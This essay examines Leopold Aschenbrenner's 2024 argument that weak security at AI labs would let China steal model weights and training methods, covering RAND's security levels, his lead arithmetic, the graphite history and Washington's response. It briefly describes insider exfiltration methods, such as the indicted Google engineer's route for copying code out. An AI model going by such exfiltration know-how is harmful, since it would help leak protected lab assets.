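# Lab security as the decisive front in a US–China AGI contest: the 2024 argument, its reception and its critics

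## What a spy could take from an AI lab, and who wrote the 2024 essays

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. The leading labs say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, uses it for AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In June 2024 he published a long series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by about 2027 and argued that American labs guarded their work so badly that China would take it. If that happened, he wrote, almost nothing else the United States did about AI would matter. Since then, people in Washington, in the labs and in AI safety research have repeated the argument, attacked it and used it for their own purposes.

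A spy inside an AI lab would find training data and source code worth stealing, but Aschenbrenner singles out the weights of the lab's models and its unpublished methods for training them.

### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the lab runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. That is large for a file, but anyone who copies it has the model.

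Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and research that went into each. RAND judged that to use a stolen copy, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations fit together. An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about 750 words. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also escapes supervision, because a lab can monitor customers who use its model over the internet and cut them off, but it cannot do either with a copy on someone else's machines.

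The need for chips limits what a thief could do with a stolen model. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner considered a rival that had obtained a model able to do research but had only a third as much computing power as the owner. If the owner could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, the rival could run about 33 million. He thought that might well be enough to build terrible weapons. A thief with very few chips, however, could run very few researchers.

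The harm from a theft also depends on which model is stolen. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, and said he was worried about the models of a few years later. That summer Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said her own company's latest model would probably not do great harm in other hands. She called it speculative that the model might speed up a bad actor later on.

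RAND studied weights partly because it thought a lab could protect them. Terabytes of data are hard to move out of a building or over a network unnoticed. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that resists copying. But a commercial model has to be online all day for its customers, which makes it hard to isolate.

### Algorithmic secrets

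Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab get more capability from the same hardware. For years the labs kept few such secrets. They published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which help a lab divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more training text. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2024 the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected them to pull ahead of everyone else as a result, provided the secrets didn't leak.

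The value of a method is easiest to see through effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

A lab with 10,000 chips can match a rival with 100,000 of the same chips if its methods are ten times as efficient. Aschenbrenner estimated that efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2. At that pace, efficiency improves by a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four, which is roughly how he reaches his claim that American secrets could be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The claim depends on the trend continuing and on Chinese labs finding none of the same improvements themselves, and the second assumption is much shakier.

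Stolen weights give the thief a single model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear. A stolen method stays useful for longer because the thief can apply it in every later training run, alongside their own inventions. However, it is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a large model.

Methods and weights are also stolen in different ways. Even a model's architecture, RAND noted, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and far more people need to know it than need to read the weights. Network monitoring won't catch an engineer who carries it out this way. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. To protect methods, he therefore mainly proposed vetting and monitoring staff and strictly limiting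 who knows what.

It is less clear how much a single leak gives away. Patel argued to Aschenbrenner that if the key idea fits on the back of a napkin, Chinese researchers should be able to find it unaided, and if it lies in a gifted researcher's intuition, a thief would have to hire the researcher. Aschenbrenner answered that a method has three layers: a basic approach that takes minutes to explain, many details that are not too complicated but that a lab has to get right, and the practical skill of keeping a huge training run going. He expected Chinese engineers to master the third by themselves. On this account, the secrets worth guarding are mainly the approach and the details.

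The best-known breach of an American lab from this period exposed methods but not model weights. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, according to a New York Times story that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

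### RAND's five security levels

For weights, at least, there is a common yardstick. RAND's authors, with Sella Nevo as the first of them, interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts which class could pull off which kind of attack. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct kinds at 38. From this work came five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each should keep a model's weights from a stronger attacker than the one below it:

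- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take whatever easy target comes along.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders who turn thief.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the leading state intelligence services.
- SL5: those same services when the lab is their top priority.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3. The labs do not publish their levels. RAND deliberately left architecture, training data and source code out of its study, which matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because a lab could in principle reach SL5 for its weights and still have its methods leak in conversation.

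### Leopold Aschenbrenner and his dismissal

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, as Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. He did some economics research, then joined the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed amid fraud in November 2022. In 2023 he moved to OpenAI's new Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The existing technique relied on human raters to judge a model's answers, and would presumably fail once the raters could no longer judge them. Security was not his job there, and in the essays he refers readers to RAND for the specifics of security.

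Accounts of what happened next differ. He told Patel that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key secrets, and that colleagues and some of the leadership mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he said, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, this made the leadership unhappy, the human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

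In the spring of 2024, a company lawyer questioned Leopold Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI and its security, and about his team's loyalty. OpenAI then searched his files and fired him for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that he would have been warned, not fired, if he had not already received a warning over the memo. He admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. He turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he would not sign the non-disclosure agreement that came with it.

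OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the 2023 hack, and told its board about it, before he joined.

Her last point conflicts with his story, because an incident that was over before he arrived cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. The New York Times treated the hack and his incident as the same event. If they were, one side has its dates wrong. He may have meant a different incident, though. Patel later added a note to the transcript saying that an item Patel had linked there was not the incident in question, but did not say what was. Both sides agree that the former employee shared a document outside the company. Whether he lost his job because of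 the memo is his word, given to an interviewer who introduced him as a friend, against a spokesperson's two sentences. His complaint about lax security could be right either way, and the hack lends it some support.

### The essays

He published the essays on his website on the same day as the Patel interview. The full series, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, is 165 pages long. Aschenbrenner used "situational awareness" to mean an understanding of how soon AGI would arrive, which he credited to a few hundred people; AI safety researchers use the term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. He first extends past trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to predict AGI around 2027. He then argues that AI systems able to do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress ending in superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than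 people at nearly all intellectual work. The next four chapters cover the challenges of building enough chips and power plants, securing the labs, controlling superintelligent systems, and staying ahead of China. Towards the end, he predicts that the US government will take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, in what he calls the Project.

"Lock Down the Labs" is the second of the four chapters on obstacles. Its position reflects Aschenbrenner's view that a secure lead over China would give time to make superintelligence safe. He also started an investment fund, named Situational Awareness after the essays, to bet on their forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund lost 67% in July 2026 but was still up 80% for the year.

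Others had worried about stolen weights before Aschenbrenner. RAND published an interim report on the subject in 2023, and in March of that year the weights of a Meta language model leaked online. Before the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies that tied stronger protections to more capable models. RAND's final report came out on 30 May 2024, days before the essays. One AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had packaged well what was already common wisdom inside the labs. His own contribution on security was the priority he gave it. He put protecting the labs, and above all their methods, ahead even of the export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and argued that lab security would decide the whole contest with China.

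## The argument that lab security decides the contest

Aschenbrenner's conclusion is that "basically nothing else we do", whether to compete with China or to make AI safe, will matter unless the labs become secure soon. He never lists his premises, and a reader has to collect them from several chapters. In order, the argument of Situational Awareness runs like this:

1. AI that can do an AI researcher's job will probably exist by about 2027. It will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows soon after.
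2. A country that reaches superintelligence a year or two before its rivals, and perhaps only months before them, will be able to defeat them militarily.
3. China can muster enough computing power to compete, and its engineers can manage large training runs. What it lacks is the methods that American labs are now inventing.
4. The labs do not protect those methods, or the weights of their models, against a determined foreign state.
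5. China will therefore take them, and an American lead of years will shrink to months or to nothing.
6. Superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands, and only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make it safe.

If all six are true, much of America's AI spending also benefits China, and the care American labs take over safety does little good, because a less careful rival has the same system.

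The evidence behind the premises varies in quality. Aschenbrenner says at the front of the essays that they draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (talk among AI people in San Francisco). The trends in computing come from published estimates, while much of what he reports about life inside the labs comes from this gossip.

### Methods now, weights later

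In June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that the labs' methods were already leaking and that the labs had to protect them at once. He thought model weights would need protection from the strongest states only by the time AGI existed, which he put three or four years off.

His urgency about methods comes from what he calls the data wall. According to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter that sets out his forecast, language models had improved largely by training on more text, and the labs were running out of it. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, has about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but then adds almost nothing. He expected the labs to get past the wall with new methods, such as training on text written by other models or letting a model attempt problems and learn from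 its mistakes. His example is AlphaGo, which first imitated expert games of Go and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself.

He argued that without such methods China would be stuck at the wall however many chips it had, and that the labs were inventing them in 2024 with the security of an ordinary start-up. He therefore predicted that within 12 to 24 months the United States would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the loss would be irreversible. Kannegieter (2024), a critic writing in the law and security publication Lawfare, gives the essays' release date as 4 June, so the window ran from June 2025 to June 2026. Whether the leak happened depends on how Chinese labs have made their progress since.

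Aschenbrenner's evidence for the leaks of 2024 was mixed. The strongest was the indictment of an engineer at Google, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security of any AI lab. Prosecutors accused the engineer of stealing AI code to take to China. According to the indictment, he pasted the code into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner's other evidence was weaker. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone on the paper that introduced Google's Gemini model to offer them jobs. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

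Protecting model weights looked less urgent but would take a long time. Keeping them from the most capable states would require new hardware, a different design of data centre and several rounds of trial and error, so a lab that expected AGI in 2027 had to start in 2024. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner took level 3 as the defence a lab would need against a state like North Korea, and level 4 as the minimum for even a chance against the strongest states at full effort. DeepMind put itself at level 0. A lab that reached AGI at that level would have to either press ahead and hand its system to China, or wait for its security to catch up and risk losing its lead.

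### The arithmetic of a lead

Aschenbrenner's most quantitative claim is that methods matter more than chips. The half OOM a year on which it rests comes from measurements of image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2021, and from a similar estimate for language models by the research group Epoch AI, which he grants is less certain. At that rate, a country whose methods are some number of years ahead has an advantage equivalent to extra computing power:

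equivalent computing power = 10^(0.5 × years of lead)

| Lead in methods | OOMs | Equivalent computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.08 | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 years | 2 | 100 times |

The 10-times figure therefore assumes a lead of about two years, and the 100-times figure a lead of four. The longest lead he mentions when discussing how much the United States needs for safety is two years. He can get to 100 times sooner by counting what he calls "unhobbling", methods that make an existing model more useful, such as by letting it reason step by step before it answers. He adds those gains to the half OOM a year but does not specify their size.

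He compares this with the export controls on advanced chips, which he estimates raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, gives the basis for a figure of that size. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip cost about $17,000 and performed roughly like Nvidia's older A100. Nvidia's H100 was about three times better and cost $20,000 to $25,000. A Chinese lab would pay between 2 and 2.6 times as much for the same performance, so 3 is the top of his own range. He adds that chips make up only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so even if chips cost three times as much, the data centre would cost a little over twice as much.

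By his figures, a one-year lead in methods is worth about as much as the controls, a two-year lead three times as much, and a six-month lead clearly less. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but that forecast depends as much on Chinese progress as on American progress. A tenfold gap opens within two years only if Chinese methods don't improve at all. If they improve at half the American pace, it would take four years.

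The two advantages also multiply. If better methods give an American lab a 10-fold advantage and better chips a 3-fold one, it has about 30 times the effective compute of a Chinese lab spending the same money. If the methods leak, the advantage falls to 3-fold. Aschenbrenner did not count on keeping even that, because he thought China might outbuild the United States. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected power, more than chips, to limit the largest data centres. He granted that Chinese models in 2024 were at best level with those of second-tier American labs, and that it was unclear how many advanced chips China could make. But he compared writing China off to writing off Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT had appeared and Google had not yet fully committed to AI.

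### A theft on the eve of the intelligence explosion

The theft he says worries him most would come just as a lab finished an AI system able to do its researchers' work. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips in use by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that these would soon work faster than people do. He expects them to make ten years' progress in methods in a single year, which is five orders of magnitude where people would have managed half of one. The AI systems would have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, which he calls the most important bottleneck. He therefore thinks a roughly millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

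A stolen model normally becomes outdated, but one that could automate AI research would build its own successors. China could use such a model to start its own intelligence explosion even if it were far behind and had never trained a comparable one. A single theft would erase the American lead, though China's speed from then on would still depend on how much computing power it could assemble.

He also worries that a thief could get the weights from the machines that answer customers' requests. Their chips will probably outnumber those that train models, and during an intelligence explosion a lab would want to run its automated researchers on them. That would put the weights on machines that he expects to have much weaker protection than the training site.

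He thought China might well move at full speed with what it stole and skip the precautions that a responsible American project would take. The United States would then feel it had to do the same.

### Why a lead of months is not enough

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what the winner would gain. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compresses a century of military invention into less than ten years, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's over Iraq.

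Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. He argues that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every warhead. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and the Gulf War comparison does not support it, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He admits that unknown limits of science could slow progress, but he thinks the overall result is clear.

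If superintelligence is that powerful, he thinks, fear of falling behind would squeeze out safety. Nobody knows how to control systems far more capable than people. An American project might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it could trust its systems, or use a large share of its computing power for that work. With a two-year lead it could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead the same pause would put it four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause. In the security chapter he writes that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none.

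The intelligence explosion makes each month of lead a much larger advantage in capability. At five orders of magnitude a year, a two-month lead is equivalent to nearly seven times the computing power, compared with 1.2 times at the ordinary pace. But the people doing safety work need calendar time to test systems and reach decisions, and a two-month lead still gives them only two months.

A long lead would also give the United States bargaining power. Once it was clear that America would win, Aschenbrenner suggests, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He does not believe that a treaty made earlier, while the race was close, would hold. The arms agreements of the 1980s held, he says, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating,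 whereas a secret crash programme of a few months might decide an AI race. His belief that only a lead can secure safety depends on this pessimism about treaties. It also assumes that a government with a two-year lead would use some of that time for caution, which is far from certain.

### What he asks for, and why only government can provide it

Aschenbrenner's short-term demands are modest. He wanted labs to adopt the habits of secretive trading firms, whose staff could give away the business in an hour's conversation and yet mostly don't. Companies could do this much themselves, and he thought it might suffice while China was not yet trying its hardest. For the period when it would be, he gave what he called a taste of the requirements:

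- data centres with no connection to outside networks ("airgapped"), under guard like the most secure military bases, for the chips that run models as well as those that train them;
- encryption in the hardware itself, and extreme scrutiny of the whole supply chain behind it;
- offices for all research staff of the kind in which officials read classified documents;
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave;
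- strict separation, so that people know only what their own work requires;
- approval by several people before anyone runs any code;
- severe limits on the use of outside software and services;
- regular attempts to break in by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, or a similar body.

Some of these measures need powers that companies lack. A company cannot vet its staff as the state vets people for clearances or threaten them with prison for leaking, and it lacks the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. Aschenbrenner notes that intelligence services have broken into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and can take over an iPhone using only its phone number. Russian hackers had recently stolen emails from Microsoft's executives. An unnamed security expert had estimated that China would probably get the weights if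 it made them its top priority, even after a private crash programme, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the probability below 10%.

In *The Project* he goes further and says that security alone is, in a sense, enough to make a government-run effort necessary. His other reasons are that he does not want a company's chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in the world, and that he doubts competing firms would slow down together when it mattered. But he thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs is fairly likely to be a major reason Washington finally acts. He forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will more or less voluntarily merge, a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site, and the combined effort might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does now. He presents this more as a prediction than a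 recommendation.

Although he wants the government to guard the labs, he expects it to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments led to the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 of federal money, and in 1941 an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. A harder problem is that his own examples of the danger from foreign spies include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, which would be responsible for protecting the labs. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect but answers that no one else has the necessary powers.

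### Two objections he answers

Security slows research, and a lab that accepts the delay may lose to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner treats this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. Suppose strict rules make every American lab 10% slower. Over two years their methods would improve by a factor of about 8 instead of 10. If the rules work, the country keeps that factor of 8 as an advantage over China. If the labs run at full speed and everything leaks, China gets the same tenfold improvement and the country gains no advantage from it. The country is better off with the rules, but a lab that adopts them alone bears the whole delay and shares the benefit with the others, so somebody has to impose them on all the labs at once.

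That sum compares perfect security with none. The case for a measure that slows a lab by 10% and stops a fifth of the leaks is much less clear. The 10% is also his illustration, not a measurement, and clearances, secure offices and separated teams might well slow a lab more. His other reply, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that he expects the government to demand a lock-down sooner or later, and a lab that has tightened its rules year by year will lose less time than one that has to change everything at the height of the race.

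Some people accepted that secrets would leak but thought America would stay ahead by being faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner answers that China could win with the same methods, since it may build larger data centres and may be less cautious. If America stayed ahead by only a month or two, it would win under the conditions he considers most dangerous. He also argues that stolen superintelligence would reach Russia, Iran and North Korea. In a footnote, he points out that the United States works hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states, even though it would remain far ahead of them if they acquired some.

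### Which premises carry the weight

Aschenbrenner argues hardest for his best-supported premise, that the labs had weak defences. Good evidence for it in 2024 included DeepMind's own rating of its security and the hack of OpenAI's internal forum. A reader can accept this premise without accepting that lab security decides the contest.

The conclusion depends most on the premise that theft is China's main way of keeping up, which he says is probably true. If Chinese labs can invent equivalent methods, or get what they need from published research and the outputs of American models, then clearances and guarded buildings would protect only a small part of the lead. In 2024 he supported this premise mainly by noting that China did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

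The argument depends almost as much on rapid AI progress. Without an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would not decide a war, and a stolen model would become outdated like any other. Good security would still be worth having, but other policies would matter too. Aschenbrenner allows "a very real chance" that progress stalls at the data wall. The conclusion also does not follow if chips remain a serious barrier, because China would then still be behind even with the same methods.

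He also has to assume that withholding knowledge can delay a capable rival long enough to matter. He supports this with one detailed historical case, from the race to build the atomic bomb.

### The graphite story

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use it. Most of them resisted, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

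The dispute was sharpest over graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they go on splitting atoms, and a good moderator absorbs few of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was scarce. In Aschenbrenner's account, Fermi finished measurements in the autumn of 1940 that suggested graphite would work. Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but gave in after further appeals. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no figure from Fermi to check against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says "ultimately doomed" their project.

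He took Szilard's quarrel with Fermi from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. For a long time, the usual view was that Bothe's error did great damage. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in several countries, still held that the error had profound consequences. It left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting the supply.

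Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and recalculated the results with modern data. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons, and physicists measure absorption in millibarns. The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Fermi and a colleague got 3.0 in April 1940, months earlier than Aschenbrenner says. Park and colleagues think the accuracy was almost certainly luck, because impurities in the commercial graphite Fermi used should have raised the figure. When American scientists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

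Bothe did make an error, but Fermi ran into the same difficulty that month. Each burned a sample of graphite and measured the ash to find out how much of the absorption came from impurities. Both underestimated it, mainly because boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, partly escapes when graphite burns. No one fully understood this process until the 1950s. Bothe measured an absorption of 9.2 millibarns in his graphite, attributed only 1.7 to impurities, and concluded that carbon itself absorbed 7.5. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Bothe's figure was uncertain by 1 millibarn, so he judged graphite unsuitable.

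Germany learned what had gone wrong without Fermi's help. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported boron in the same make of graphite, and the German army's review of the project in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity. The army rejected graphite anyway, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues think that was true for Germany. By their corrected figures, the German graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor. Most of the difference came from the Americans' raw material, a very pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and from a government order that gave the physicists the use of the manufacturer's whole capacity. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for making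 steel.

EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), the journal publisher's account of the study, calls the German choice a rational response to these shortages. If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe's colleagues might have become suspicious a few months sooner and perhaps looked for purer carbon while the army was still interested, but they still would not have had the coke. The claim that secrecy over one number doomed the German bomb is therefore wrong.

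Secrecy may still have done some good. *New report* (2015), a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI of a case study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though perhaps not enough to matter, since it fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The same summary describes an episode that supports Aschenbrenner's argument better than the graphite case does. In 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several governments started weapons programmes as a result. But his paper alerted governments to what was possible, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to protect the details of how to do it. In the graphite case, both sides had worked out much of the physics, but the Americans had better raw material and the industry to use it. In the AI contest, those advantages would correspond more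 to chips and power stations than to secrets.

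## How Washington received the argument

By 2025 people in Washington were talking about AGI, a race with China and a new Manhattan Project, much as Aschenbrenner had a year earlier. His influence on this is hard to judge, because others had made parts of the argument before June 2024, and a politician who already held these views could agree with him without having read the essays. The strongest evidence of his influence comes from texts that cite the essays and officials who credit them, but there are few of either.

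### The summer of 2024

Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials had circulated the essays and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, but it did not name any of these people. It did name Ivanka Trump, who praised the essays on social media in September 2024, while her father was running for president. She held no office, and her praise does not show that the essays influenced policy.

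Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years at OpenAI, told Fortune that his first reaction to the essays was weariness at yet another AI manifesto. After reading it, he thought that some general or security official would read it too and decide that it "requires action". By 2025 he was worried about which action. He thought the message that had reached Washington was that the United States must speed up AI at all costs to beat China. It had arrived just as people who already wanted speed were gaining power, including the investor Marc Andreessen and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Aaronson said that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe that message, people who did would use his essay.

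Aschenbrenner wanted more data centres and power plants, but he also wanted labs to accept slower research to protect their secrets. A reader who cares only about speed can use his argument selectively, backing the construction while ignoring the security measures.

Six weeks after the essays appeared, a leak gave an early sign of what the next administration might want. According to The Washington Post's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch Manhattan Projects for defense* (2024), allies of the former president were drafting an executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and review AI regulations they thought burdensome. It would also create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries. The resemblance to the essays is mostly superficial, since Aschenbrenner wanted a single project to build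 AGI, guarded by the state. The phrase "Manhattan Project" is also weak evidence of a link, because Americans have long used it for any big government push.

The essays also drew replies from people who write for security officials. Kannegieter's reply, published in Lawfare on 2 August, disputed the forecast of AGI by 2027, on which the urgency of the rest of the argument depends. The Free Press later opened an article about who should control the most dangerous AI systems by recalling Aschenbrenner's warning. By then he was a standard reference that writers could cite without accepting his proposals.

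### A memorandum already on order

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. He told the intelligence agencies to look harder for foreign operations against the AI industry and to find the points in its supply chain that an adversary could disrupt. He also wanted AI developers to get timely information about hackers and spies.

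These orders fit Aschenbrenner's picture of the threat but fall well short of his remedy, because agencies would only warn the labs, which would remain responsible for their own security. The essays did not prompt the memorandum, which Biden had requested in his executive order on AI of October 2023, seven months before Aschenbrenner published. Officials were still working on it when the essays came out, so the essays may have influenced the text, but it does not cite them.

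### The Commission's Manhattan Project

A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission echoed the argument much more prominently in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security consequences of trade with China. Its 12 members unanimously approved the report, which made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first of those ten was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

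The Commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These standards differ, because a system that only matched people would meet the first but not the second. The second, stricter standard is closer to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence than to his AGI.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI industry a "DX rating". Under the Pentagon's system for ranking orders, suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

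Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan the following year, worked out what the rating would mean in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published the same week. The government could not seize property, but it would get priority access to every AI chip Nvidia sells, computing time in existing data centres, the labs' models, and even electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to command over any part of the economy that officials judged necessary, at an open-ended cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

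He found almost nothing in the report to justify the recommendation. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in its roughly 800 pages, although one chapter deals at length with American and Chinese competition in AI. The Commission had held six public hearings that year, including one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 witnesses. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, gave the Reuters reporter Tong a reason, saying "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter on AI competition offers little support for that claim, since it never mentions AGI. Tong also noted that the Commission offered no specific investment strategy.

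Ball suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted the recommendation to test the public's reaction. He pointed to the prose, particularly a phrase about AGI that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. That is weak evidence, since the Commission's executive summary uses the more ordinary "surpass". The lack of an argument for the recommendation is better evidence. All 12 members voted for the report, but a vote on the whole document does not show how many of them cared about this item.

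The essays plausibly influenced the recommendation, but nobody has documented that they did. The timing fits, and both contain the idea of a government programme to win a race to AGI. However, the recommendation credits no one, and a commissioner with friends in the technology industry could have picked up the idea from them. Harris and Harris (2025) reported in *America's Superintelligence Project* that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made it widely known.

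Whatever its origin, the recommendation leaves out lab security, which Aschenbrenner thought was the most important part of the argument. The Commission proposed to give the companies money and priority access to supplies without asking for any security measures in return. If the labs leak as badly as he says, such a programme would also fund China's AI.

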